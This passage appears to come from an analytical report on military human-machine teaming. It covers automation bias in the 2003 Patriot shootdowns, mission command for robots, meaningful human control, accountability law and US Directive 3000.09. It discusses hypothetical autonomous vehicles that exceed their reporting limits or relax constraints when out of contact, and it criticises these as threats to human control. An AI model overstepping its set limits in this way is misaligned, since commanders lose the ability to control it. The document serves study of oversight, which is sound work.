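A *Washington Post* story from December 2004, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, reports Central Command's finding that two batteries and a command center all mistook the aircraft for a missile. Their agreement added little evidence if all three relied on the same faulty track. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers also violated standard launch procedures, but the published summary did not say which ones. An Army board recommended reprimanding the headquarters officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what they were trained to do.

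The crew that fired on the Tornado followed procedures that themselves placed too much trust in the machine. Nothing in the official findings suggests that the crew first judged the aircraft to be friendly and then deferred to the software. They had almost no information with which to judge for themselves, and the Army had largely determined their response beforehand by training crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had also spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied."

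The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not the 2003 Iraq war, in which allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. With so many friendly aircraft, even excellent software raises many false alarms. At a hypothetical error rate of one friendly flight in 10,000 mistaken for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms and nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be wrong. By Hawley's count, two of the Patriots' 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. A crew trained to expect missiles had little reason to think that such a large share of alarms could be false.

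After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defense. The rule prevented crews from deferring to the software. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, and in Hawley's view the rule took the Patriot out of combat.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The simplest remedy is to have people record their own judgment before they see the machine's, but this is not enough to prevent deference. Every participant did this in the studies by Holbrook and colleagues and by Horowitz and Kahn, and in the drone experiments most people still reversed their answers when the robot disagreed. Recording a judgment first might reduce deference, but testing that would require a comparison group that saw the advice first. The record also shows who changed their mind and in which direction.

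Holbrook and colleagues propose stronger versions, such as requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI, but the task was planning healthy meals. In Humr and Canan's study of image labels, people who had to state an opinion were, if anything, slightly more willing to delegate. Deliberation also takes time. A 15-second pause would have used a quarter of the minute the Patriot crew had, and they had no independent information to deliberate about.

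Showing the machine's uncertainty should help people tell a borderline alarm from a clear one, but the evidence is indirect because none of these experiments displayed the uncertainty of each answer. General warnings seem to have little effect, since Holbrook's robots told people they were fallible and still swayed most decisions. Describing an adviser as still in testing made cadets more cautious but had almost no effect on young civilians. In the full nine-country sample, describing the AI as thoroughly tested raised the rate of switching after its advice by only about 2 percentage points, and people with little trust in AI mostly ignored it.

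Showing what an answer is based on may be more useful than showing a percentage. A display reading "missile: steep descent, no transponder reply" would have shown the Patriot crew that their transponder check added nothing new. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs prompt people to check the machine's output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

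Training people on the machine's failures has the most direct military experience behind it, though no controlled trial supports it. One argument for it comes from a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Soldiers who have only seen a system succeed have had no practice in spotting its mistakes, and exercises can include failures that rarely occur in real operations.

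The content of training matters as well as the amount. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short introduction to AI could make complete beginners more deferential, if the knowledge itself causes the difference. Warning people about errors may not be enough on its own either. In the simulated drone crews, participants who had learned to expect errors from the software pilot trusted it more but handled its failures no better.

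Since 2003, the Army has added incidents like the two shootdowns to Patriot training and taught operators how to query the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change may be that the Army now accepts that the system can be wrong. But as of 2017, training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. During tests of new Patriot software, crews kept making the kinds of mistakes seen in 2003, especially in situations they had never practiced.

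## Delegating decisions to a robot under mission command

When a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet in 2003, the battalion officer had meant only to prepare the launchers, but nothing in the battery's software represented that purpose. A human subordinate who knew it might have asked whether the officer meant to authorize a launch. Western armies train officers to work from a superior's purpose under mission command, and some researchers now propose commanding robots the same way. The proposal depends on which parts of command a person can hand to a machine, and on whether a machine can follow a purpose as well as an instruction.

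### What a commander can hand over

Australian doctrine, quoted by Hepworth and colleagues, lists five elements of command, which are responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. The last two are things a commander does rather than has.

Decision-making is the easiest thing to delegate, and a scout robot that picks its own path already makes some decisions. Authority, the right to act on those decisions, is delegated along with them. If a squad leader puts the upper floor off limits and leaves the rest open, the robot has authority over its route on the ground floor and doesn't need approval for each turn.

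A robot can be responsible for watching the north door in the sense that someone has given it the job, but moral responsibility requires more. Devitt (2023), in a chapter also titled *Meaningful Human Command*, says that people are morally responsible for a decision if they made it freely, knew enough, were capable of making it and could reasonably foresee its consequences. These conditions also apply to a commander who sends out a robot. If nobody can foresee how the robot will behave, the commander's moral responsibility is weaker, but the robot does not become morally responsible.

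Accountability means answering for the result. In a US Army War College podcast with Lushenko and Henschke, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, the philosopher Sparrow points out that computers will not stand trial for war crimes and cannot explain to a grieving relative why a son came home in a body bag. A robot can, however, log what it did, which helps an inquiry decide which people should answer.

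Leadership is harder to classify because a machine can divide up work among soldiers, which is part of a leader's job, but cannot set an example by sharing their danger.

### Mission command and its principles

Under mission command, the commander states a purpose, a desired outcome and how much risk is acceptable, and subordinates choose the method. The idea goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army. NATO has adopted it as its command philosophy, though its members practice it differently. Hepworth and colleagues compare the principles listed by NATO and five national armies, and no principle appears on all six lists.

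They focus on six common principles and ask whether each can apply to a machine. The table shows their answers beside Bunker's 2020 assessment.

| Principle | What it asks for | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | Commander and subordinates have confidence in one another | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Everyone grasps the problem, the purpose and the risks | In part | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
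| Commander's intent | A short statement of purpose, method and end state guides everyone's actions | In part | Yes |
| Mission orders | Orders state the result and leave out the method | In part | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Subordinates act on their own to reach the end state, within the intent | In part | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | People weigh the risks of acting and of waiting, then act decisively | Yes | Yes |

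Mutual trust does not apply between a commander and a robot, because the commander can have confidence in the robot but the robot has no attitude toward the commander. This matters less for reporting mistakes, which a lieutenant who distrusts a captain may hide, because a robot has no career to protect. It matters more for questioning orders, because a lieutenant who knows the captain well may notice that an order sounds out of character and query it.

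Hepworth and colleagues raise Bunker's rating for shared understanding from "partial" to "yes" because a machine can hold a working model of the mission, its objectives and its limits. But they also say that researchers measure shared understanding only from the human side, and that nobody has measured, formalized or even defined the machine's side. Bunker's rating fits that evidence better.

Intent and orders translate well for a robot when they contain quantities. A robot can calculate how to "return within twenty minutes", but to follow "don't alarm the residents" it must predict what will alarm them. Bunker rated both principles as partial because the battlefield is uncertain and broad missions carry many implied tasks. Language models have since made spoken orders much easier for machines to interpret, so a somewhat higher rating is reasonable, but someone still has to turn the order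 into goals and limits that the robot's other software can use.

It can be hard to tell a robot's initiative from a fault. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant unless told otherwise, because a quirk in its programming makes it favor a familiar radio beacon. The soldiers might decide that it has bonded with the sergeant and start treating it like a working dog. They could then expect it to look after the sergeant under fire.

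The "yes" for risk acceptance is the most generous rating. A machine can estimate the chance of being seen on each of three routes and stay below a limit, probably more consistently than a tired officer. But the commander still has to accept the risk, which also means deciding that a goal is worth someone's life and living with that decision.

### What meaningful human control requires

Most debate about autonomous weapons has concerned control rather than command. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, credit Article 36, a British campaign group, with making "meaningful human control" central to it. The phrase has many supporters but no agreed definition, and Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* notes that people often consider it vague and impractical. Hepworth and colleagues identify four elements that definitions usually share:

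- Operators have enough training, and get clear enough information from the system, to make informed decisions about using it.
- They have a way to intervene, such as switching the system off or stopping an attack on a particular target, and enough time to understand the situation first.
- Engineers have designed and tested the system so that it behaves predictably and reliably.
- A framework of accountability covers the system's whole life, from design to retirement.

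An army can do training, testing and most of the work on accountability before a mission, but live information and the ability to intervene depend on what happens during it. These two also depend on each other. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have declined to fire, but it had no independent information on which to base a refusal.

### The argument for commanding instead of controlling

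Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing meaningful human control with meaningful human command, in which a machine acts on its own within a human commander's intent. Their argument has three premises:

1. Continuous human control fails when the enemy cuts the link or when events move too fast for a person.
2. A commander can delegate authority within a stated intent.
3. A machine can act within that intent.

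The jamming in Ukraine and the time an operator needs to stop a fast machine are good evidence that continuous control fails. But this is an argument only against continuous control, and the four elements don't require anyone to steer a robot from moment to moment. A commander who limits a robot to one valley for one hour has controlled it in a meaningful way before it leaves. The robot also doesn't have to carry on if the link breaks, because the commander can decide beforehand what it should do instead.

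Armies delegate authority every day, and Hepworth and colleagues argue that a chain of human decisions always leads up to a machine's deployment. However, when a captain delegates to a lieutenant, the lieutenant can refuse an unlawful order and may face a court for obeying one. Delegating to a robot moves decisions downward without adding such a person. The delegation can also go further than the commander intended, because under this proposal a machine may split its mission into parts and assign them to other machines. If each handover preserves every limit in the original order 95 percent of the time, three handovers preserve them all 86 percent of the time.

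The claim that a machine can act within a commander's intent has the weakest support, a fictional story in which an uncrewed vehicle must carry an unconscious soldier to surgery. The vehicle offers the commander three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one, and a well-hidden one that is slow and steep. The commander chooses the partly covered route and puts concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report at once if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits, and must notify the commander with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time.

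The trail turns out to be dusty, so the vehicle slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2 to 3 percent. It then reaches a fallen tree, and the detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle's message to the commander doesn't get through, but it takes the detour anyway. When contact returns, the commander approves, and the soldier reaches surgery.

Most officers would probably want the vehicle to do this, but Hepworth and colleagues say that it exceeded its risk threshold to serve the larger mission. If the two delays are cumulative, a journey planned to take 60 minutes takes almost 66, though the commander had wanted to be told about any detour that added more than three. The story therefore shows a machine interpreting its limits, and an army that wants machines to do that can't also promise that they will stay within them.

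In the story, the vehicle also relaxes its constraints when it loses contact in the dead zone. This can be reasonable for an ambulance. If an armed robot worked this way, an enemy could use a jammer to loosen the restrictions on its weapon, perhaps to provoke an attack on civilians. The safer rule for weapons is to reduce the robot's authority when the link fails.

### When the purpose changes out of contact

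Because of the fallen tree, the vehicle could not carry out its task as planned, but the purpose of the task had not changed. Delegation is tested harder when the purpose of an order changes while the robot is out of contact.

Suppose a commander sends an armed robot to a bridge at noon. Its order is to stop enemy military vehicles from crossing before six o'clock, so that the enemy can't reinforce a village. At two o'clock, the robot loses contact. At three, the two sides agree that civilians may leave the village over the bridge, and the enemy lends army trucks to carry them. The robot sees an army truck, identifies it correctly and fires. It has stayed within the time, place, type of target and intent as the commander stated it.

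A sergeant at the same bridge without a radio wouldn't know about the agreement either. Human subordinates also fail this test. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, kept fighting in the Philippine jungle until 1974 because nobody he trusted had told him that the Second World War was over. But the sergeant might see children in the back of the truck, or notice that it is leaving the village, whereas reinforcements would be arriving, and hold fire because the scene no longer fits the reason for the order.

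Engineers could program a robot to look for white flags or check the direction of travel. It is harder to make it recognize what a sign means if nobody listed it. Recent AI models can draw many such inferences from an image and a written order, so the open question is how reliably they do this under battlefield conditions. An army could test this by cutting the link to the robot during an exercise, then changing the exercise's purpose and leaving some clues in the scene. It could then count how often the robot stops when it should and how often it stops for no reason.

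No amount of inference helps when the scene contains no clue. The commander's protection is then an expiry time, and a simple model shows what it should depend on. Suppose the purpose of an order lapses at a constant average rate *λ*, so that the chance it has lapsed after a time *t* without contact is 1 − e^(−*λt*). Let *V* be the benefit of acting on an order that is still valid and *L* the harm of acting on one that has lapsed, both compared with doing nothing. Acting is worthwhile on average only until:

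*t* = (1/*λ*) × ln(1 + *V*/*L*)

If purposes last ten hours on average, and a mistaken delivery of water does as much harm as a valid one does good, a supply robot should carry on for nearly seven hours. If a mistaken attack does twenty times as much harm as a valid one does good, an armed robot should stop after 29 minutes. The robot at the bridge would then have stopped firing about half an hour before the agreement took effect.

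Even 29 minutes is probably too long, because the model assumes that broken links and changed purposes are unrelated, whereas an enemy is most likely to jam radios just as it starts something new. The model also depends on an estimate of how much harm a mistaken attack would do, which a commander must make rather than the robot.

The premise that a machine can act within a commander's intent therefore holds best where purposes are stable and mistakes do little harm, as in carrying supplies, mapping and some kinds of scouting. For these tasks, meaningful human command is a sensible way to organize a unit. For the use of force, it needs limits that the machine may not reinterpret, and the machine's authority must expire. These restrictions restore much of what supporters of meaningful human control wanted, and they still apply if communication fails. Hepworth and colleagues themselves list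 communication between commander and robot as a basic requirement, which makes sense only if much of it happens before the mission.

### Decisions made in advance

Devitt introduced the term "meaningful human command" with a different mechanism in mind. Careful moral reasoning takes time, and training can't speed it up the way it speeds up a pilot's reflexes. Some machines, such as software defending a network against a cyberattack, act too fast for such reasoning. Others, such as a submarine drone crossing an ocean at a few knots, act so slowly that nobody could stay attentive. A swarm presents too many actions at once.

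Devitt bases the "advance control directive" on the advance care directive, in which people record what medical treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Commanders and their advisers would decide in advance what a machine may do in various situations. They would first work with the machine in trials, exercises and simulations that run at a human pace. For example, engineers could slow down a cyber defense until people could follow each decision, or compress months of undersea surveillance into an afternoon.

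The Bluebottle, an uncrewed Australian surveillance boat, already mixes the two kinds of supervision. It crosses the ocean by itself but switches to remote operation when avoiding a collision or when something else needs human oversight.

A directive gives a machine less room than an intent does, because it specifies which actions are permitted in foreseen situations, whereas an intent lets the machine choose its own actions. This makes the machine easier to test and makes it easier to identify who wrote the directive. A directive would have saved the people on the bridge if someone had thought to include evacuations. But ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether civilians are present or the link is working, combine in 1,024 ways, so the people writing the directive would have to use general rules and accept that some combinations will produce results they never considered.

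The medical comparison also has limits. A patient's directive concerns their own body, while a commander's mainly affects other people. When a patient's directive doesn't fit the circumstances, doctors and relatives can discuss what the patient would have wanted, but a machine out of contact has no one to consult. Devitt presents the commander's directive as a method to develop and does not specify the legal or ethical rules it should contain.

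Annett and Giordano, researchers at the US National Defense University writing in a personal capacity, propose keeping people more closely involved. Their model in *Losing the Loop* (2026), Synthesized Command and Control (SYNTHComm), divides autonomy into five levels, from software that only analyzes data to machines that direct themselves in complex surroundings. At the lower levels, people must question the machine's output. At the middle level, they must intervene at set points rather than monitor passively. At the highest levels, people exercise judgment through design, testing before deployment, and doctrine. Commanders would adjust the level to the mission and its risks. Machines would have to stop for human approval whenever a situation escalated past a set threshold, and would keep logs that investigators could audit.

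A month later, Annett and Giordano (2026) described a somewhat different version of the proposal in *Synthesized Command & Control*. They would build the commander's intent and limits into the machine so that these apply continuously, in place of occasional human intervention. This is close to Hepworth and colleagues' view. In August, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) argued in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* that machines could do the observing, the acting and much of the orienting in a decision cycle, but that the decision to use force must stay wholly human. Handing that decision to machines would gain speed but lose accountability, an exchange they call unacceptable.

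These versions fit together if the built-in limits govern everything except force, but they leave open the hardest case, in which a machine reaches a mandatory checkpoint without a working link to a human. *Losing the Loop* doesn't say what the machine should do then. An incoming missile may destroy what it was guarding if it waits, but the checkpoint isn't mandatory if the machine can go ahead without approval. Nobody has tested SYNTHComm, advance control directives or meaningful human command with a real unit.

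### Approving, correcting and overseeing

Any division of authority depends on people doing the part assigned to them. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a study carried out with the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Their 41 participants, most with little or no drone experience, each supervised four simulated drones looking for a safe convoy route. The drones found people on the ground, and a human or a machine had to label each one friendly, enemy or neutral. Every participant flew a five-minute mission under each of four arrangements.

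| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the software does with a label | Nothing | Suggests one | Selects one for approval | Applies one itself |
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose the wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

People did better, with less stress and effort, when the software selected or applied the label. Advice alone hardly helped, because they still had to do the labeling. Consent and veto did not differ significantly on these three measures, but participants left more of the software's wrong labels uncorrected under veto than under any other arrangement. Rebensky and colleagues conclude that consent offers the best balance. The differences in route choice follow roughly the same pattern but are too small to rely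 on. Even the largest, four wrong choices against none, would arise by chance about one time in eight.

The drones missed two targets in each mission and mislabeled two more when they did the labeling. Without supervision, they would have scored about 83 or 85 percent, depending on which of the two reported target totals is right. Human supervision under consent or veto therefore added only about one correct target per mission, out of the four that the drones had got wrong. Participants knew that the drones made mistakes about one time in ten and had little to do but look for them, so a squad leader under fire would probably catch fewer.

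The study's "veto" is also weaker than an ordinary veto, because the software applied its label first and the participant could change it afterward. That is adequate for marks on a map but not for a shot, which can't be undone. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that consent may suit surveillance, while missile strikes may call for advice, which leaves the choice to the person.

Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the four arrangements, which gave the drones different amounts of authority. This result needs some caution because the researchers had removed six people with unusually high or low scores on trust or distrust. If the arrangements provoked strong reactions in a few people, removing them would make a difference in trust harder to find.

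### When the machine assigns the work

*Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015) describes an MIT experiment in which a robot sometimes assigned work to people, whereas in the drone study the machines worked for the person. Each of 24 civilians led a mock factory team with a mobile robot as co-leader and a human assistant. The team had to fetch and assemble eight kits of Lego parts. The participant assigned all the tasks in one trial and only their own in another, and the robot assigned everything in a third.

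Planning took an average of 315 seconds when the participant assigned all the tasks, 108 when they chose only their own, and 30 when the robot assigned them all. Assembly then took 582, 564 and 520 seconds respectively. Giving the robot full authority cut the total time from about 15 minutes to just over nine, and more than 80 percent of the saving came from faster planning. Participants did each kind of planning only once, with pen and paper, so practice might have narrowed the gap.

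Participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the tasks, and least willing if they had to assign them all themselves. The researchers had expected people to prefer sharing control. Some participants strongly disagreed with letting the robot decide. One wrote, "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers." Others suggested letting the robot assign tasks while people kept the right to override it.

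Participants who could choose their own tasks took on about 12 percent more work than the robot would have given them. In a second experiment, the co-leader was a human who secretly used the same scheduling software, and participants who could choose their own tasks took on about 11 percent less. People may have been reluctant to leave work to a robot, or unsure how best to use it. A squad leader who did the same would be overloaded while the robot was idle.

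The robot at MIT decided who did what, but the experimenters had set the goal, and the software had data on how long each person took for each job. Participants handed over a tedious calculation, and nobody could get hurt. The results are good evidence that people will accept a machine's assignments under those conditions, but they don't help much in predicting whether soldiers would obey a robot's order to cross a street under fire.

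### Centaurs and minotaurs

Military writers call a team in which humans direct machines a centaur team, and one in which a machine directs humans a minotaur team. Hepworth and colleagues report that US military cadets surveyed by Lushenko and Sparrow were more willing to deploy in centaur teams. The survey measured the cadets' stated preferences, and most of them had presumably never taken an order from a machine.

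The cadets and the MIT participants may not disagree, because the machine's authority in the factory was narrow and saved people a chore, whereas on deployment it would include deciding who goes through a door first. An experiment could show how much of the difference comes from danger by varying it while keeping the task the same, but neither study did this.

In an experiment described in Brookings' *Trust but verify*, Lushenko varied nine attributes of AI-enabled weapons and asked military officers how willing they would be to work with them. The officers' trust depended on a combination of technical specifications, effectiveness and oversight. According to Lushenko and colleagues, senior officers have learned to support systems they distrust because their institution regards the technology as decisive.

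Lushenko believes that training could bring cadets to trust minotaur teams, in which a machine gives humans orders, about as much as they trust machines that help with strategic decisions. Henschke replies that the cadets' trust matters less than whether the machine is trustworthy. If training raised their trust while the machine stayed the same, they could overtrust it, which is more dangerous than overtrusting a machine that takes orders from them.

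Sparrow is more concerned about how broad the delegated task is. Orders such as "Occupy this territory" and "Win this war" also state a purpose and leave the method open, but Sparrow thinks decisions at that level should not be given to a machine. Sparrow also imagines a soldier at a checkpoint whose only explanation to local people is "A computer told me to be here."

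## Who answers for the decision and what the rules require

If a soldier at a checkpoint can say only that a computer gave the order, local people can still ask who put the computer in charge. Some philosophers think that, for certain acts of an autonomous machine, this question has no good answer. Andreas Matthias named the problem the responsibility gap in 2004, and Sparrow applied it to weapons in 2007. In outline, the argument is:

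1. People answer only for what they could foresee and control.
2. Nobody could foresee or control some of the acts of an autonomous robot.
3. So nobody answers for those acts.

Sparrow argues that a war is just only if someone can fairly take responsibility for the deaths in it, and that armies therefore should not use a weapon that leaves nobody responsible.

The first premise is roughly right about blame and punishment, but people can answer for things in other ways. The owner of a dangerous animal may have to pay for injuries it causes even after taking every care. A government can compensate a family when nobody was at fault, and an inquiry can make an officer explain a decision that proves reasonable.

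The second premise is true of many single acts but of far fewer kinds of act. The robot in the woodland example identifies vehicles correctly 60 percent of the time among trees. Nobody can foresee which of its labels will be wrong, but anyone with the test results could calculate how likely errors are. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten labels is wrong is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4 percent.

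Hepworth and colleagues give the usual reply to the argument, which is that a chain of human decisions always precedes a robot's deployment. But being in that chain doesn't make someone responsible, since it also includes the mechanic who fitted the robot's wheels. The reply works only if somebody in the chain could have known enough to decide differently.

### Ten seconds and a farm truck

Suppose an army uses the same robot to find targets for a missile. A farm truck carrying irrigation pipes is parked under some trees. The robot labels it a rocket launcher and recommends an attack. The operator looks at the picture for ten seconds and accepts the recommendation, and the missile kills two farmworkers.

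| Person | What they decided | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | To accept the label | What the picture showed, and that the truck was among trees |
| Commander | To use the robot in woodland, and how many recommendations one operator would handle | The robot's test results in woodland, and how long the operator had for each recommendation |
| Procurer | To buy the robot and accept it for service | Whether the trials had included woodland and farm vehicles |
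| Designer | Which images to train it on, and what the screen would show | Which vehicles the software confused, and whether the operator could see its uncertainty |

The operator's share of the blame depends on why the decision took ten seconds. There is no need to rush a decision about a parked truck, so an operator who had time to look again and didn't was careless. But if recommendations arrive six times a minute, the operator has only ten seconds for each. A commander who assigns that many to one operator has in effect set the time limit, and operators under time pressure can be expected to defer to the recommendations.

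Whether the commander was careless depends partly on what the procurer told them. If the trials showed 60 percent accuracy in woodland and the commander had the report, sending the robot there to pick targets was reckless. If the report gave only an average for all terrain, the commander could have asked for more detail, but the procurer should have supplied it. The designer may have warned the army about woodland in a manual that nobody passed on. An army could settle much of this beforehand by having each person sign for the test results they receive.

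At least one of the four could have prevented the deaths, so there is no gap in this case, but each can blame another. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator of an automated system who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The operator is the most likely candidate here, because the log records who pressed the button and when.

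The argument is stronger if everyone was careful. If the trials covered woodland and farm trucks thoroughly, the operator studied the picture for two minutes, and the pipes really did look like launch tubes, then nobody deserves blame for the two deaths. But the same can happen when a human spotter makes the mistake. In October 2015, a US gunship crew attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, mistaking it for a building that the Taliban had seized, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a war crime, because its investigators found that those involved had not known they were attacking a hospital.

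Killings for which no one is to blame therefore already happen without autonomous robots, but the robots could make them more common. Using them also removes a person whom an inquiry could question about what they saw and thought.

### What a commander must have known

The law of war has a rule for holding superiors liable for what others do. Under command responsibility, a commander can be guilty because of crimes that subordinates committed, even without ordering them. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, sets these conditions for military commanders:

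- Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime covered by the treaty.
- The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.
- The commander knew about the crime or, in the circumstances, should have known that the forces were committing it or about to.
- The commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or refer it for investigation.

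Courts differ on how much a commander must have known to be held responsible for their troops' crimes. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required that the commander "had reason to know." In the Čelebići case in 2001, its appeal judges held that this meant having information that pointed to possible crimes, and that neglecting to seek such information was not enough. The Rome Statute's "should have known" seems to demand more of commanders, and judges at the International Criminal Court have read it as a duty to find out what one's troops are doing. The United States, Russia and China have not joined that court.

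The difference would matter for robots. A commander who has read that a robot misidentifies four in ten vehicles in woodland has been warned under either standard. A commander who never asked for the test results might escape liability under the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard but not under the Rome Statute's.

The rule still fits robots badly, because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. A robot can't commit one because it has no intentions. The operator who accepted the label probably didn't commit one either, since the war crime of attacking civilians under the Rome Statute requires intent, and the operator believed the truck was a launcher. Without an underlying crime, the commander can't be guilty of failing to prevent or punish it.

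Punishing a machine is also pointless. A commander who learns that a soldier has shot prisoners must see that the case reaches investigators, which may deter others. If a robot shoots prisoners, the commander can only withdraw it, restrict it or report the fault. The commander may also lack effective control over the robot. In 2018, the International Criminal Court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had committed crimes in the Central African Republic, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered the limits on what a distant commander could do. A commander whose robot is out of radio contact could offer a similar defense, despite having chosen to send it where contact might fail.

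In one respect, a commander can know more about a robot than about a soldier. If one robot makes an error, others with the same software may make it too, whereas one soldier's crime reveals little about the rest of the platoon.

A better starting point is the commander's own duty when choosing a weapon and a target. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The commander's duty is the same whether the report came from a scout, a camera or an autonomous robot. In the truck case, one question is whether anyone could have sent a drone for a second look. But the law has no strong criminal penalty for carelessness, and a careless breach is more likely to bring discipline than a war crimes trial.

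Diplomats disagree about whether autonomous weapons call for new law. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the UN talks on these weapons, said some want new rules to close "supposed accountability gaps," ThePrint reported in March 2026. Existing law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. That can be a reason for new rules, but it also means people still have those duties when a machine carries out the attack.

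### Users as handlers

Wood proposes assigning responsibility before anything goes wrong by treating the user of an autonomous system like the handler of a working dog. A combat dog is well trained but opaque, and it may act against its handler's wishes. Armies use such dogs anyway because the handler knows the animal and decides when to take off the muzzle. If the dog bites the wrong person, the handler is responsible for having unmuzzled it.

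Wood prefers this comparison to two others. Some writers liken autonomous weapons to child soldiers, but children in war are far more unpredictable than any weapon an army could lawfully field. The other comparison is to a centaur, half human and half horse. It suggests that the machine is an extension of the person, when the machine may do something the person never intended.

Wood thinks handlers need familiarity more than technical knowledge. A dog's owner often trusts it more than an animal psychologist would, despite knowing less about why dogs behave as they do. Wood admits that this trust doesn't automatically make an owner good at predicting what the dog will do, and that some technical knowledge is also necessary.

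Armies usually give soldiers a finished system and teach them to operate it, but Wood proposes that future handlers be present while engineers train the software. They would see its training data and its mistakes, and would try to trick or break it. In the field, an officer could order a handler to carry out a task with the machine, but the handler would judge whether using it there was lawful and could halt a strike. Afterward, the handler would help technicians trace faults and have a say in any retraining.

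A handler who had watched the robot confuse pipes with launch tubes might well have stopped the attack on the farm truck, but only if given more than ten seconds to decide and the authority to refuse. Without that time and authority, calling the operator a handler would only make the operator easier to blame.

Wood also sets out where the comparison fails:

- A dog's mistake affects one place, but networked robots can repeat one system's mistake across many vehicles.
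- Dogs fail through fear or frenzy, while software fails because of programming errors, jamming or corrupted training data, so handlers have to learn different warning signs.
- A dog's mistake often has a cause specific to the moment, whereas a machine's may reveal a fault throughout the system.
- A dog can show sincere attachment, but a robot can only display programmed signs of it.

Soldiers can also become dangerously attached to robots. Wood cites a report of a bomb disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot, which defeats the purpose of sending a machine. One remedy would be to pair the handler with software that is loaded into a cheap vehicle before each mission, so that losing the vehicle would not mean losing the teammate.

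Familiarity with a robot also does little to reveal its rare failures. If a robot makes a certain dangerous error once in 1,000 runs, a handler who watches 300 training runs has a 26 percent chance of seeing it. The handler would need to watch about 3,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance. But 500 robots with the same software, each doing 20 runs a week, would make the error about ten times a week. Handlers who shared their logs could learn about failures that none of them would be likely to see alone. Dog handlers cannot do this to the same extent. A software update could make some of that knowledge obsolete, so handlers would need to retrain with each major version.

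Wood presents the proposal as a sketch for others to develop. The closest test is the experiment at Camp Lejeune, where Marines who believed they had trained a robot trusted it no more than the other Marines did. The experiment didn't measure whether they could predict the robot's failures, which is the benefit Wood expects.

### US Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised by the Biden administration in January 2023. In June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum ordering an update within 90 days. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), Chinese state news agency Xinhua's summary of a *Washington Post* report.

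The central rule of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons, is that designers must allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, explains this as human involvement in broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. An army can therefore comply without having a person control the weapon by hand, approve each shot or be present at the moment of attack.

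The directive also requires developers to test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and see its status, and must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must complete an attack within a time and area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request further input. Wood points out that the directive calls for personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology but does not explain how they should get it.

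It sets no minimum time for a decision. It also treats a weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected as semi-autonomous, even if software found and identified them. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the approval from senior Pentagon officials that most other autonomous weapons need before development and again before fielding. The missile system in the truck case would probably count as semi-autonomous because the operator accepted each target. Ten seconds of human attention could therefore be enough to exempt a weapon from this review, although the general rule on human judgment would still apply. Certain defensive weapons that an operator supervises, such as those protecting a base from a sudden missile attack, are also exempt from the review.

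### The 2026 weapons talks

Governments discuss international rules on these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Between 2024 and 2026, the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts drafted possible elements of an agreement. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated December 18, defined autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon does.

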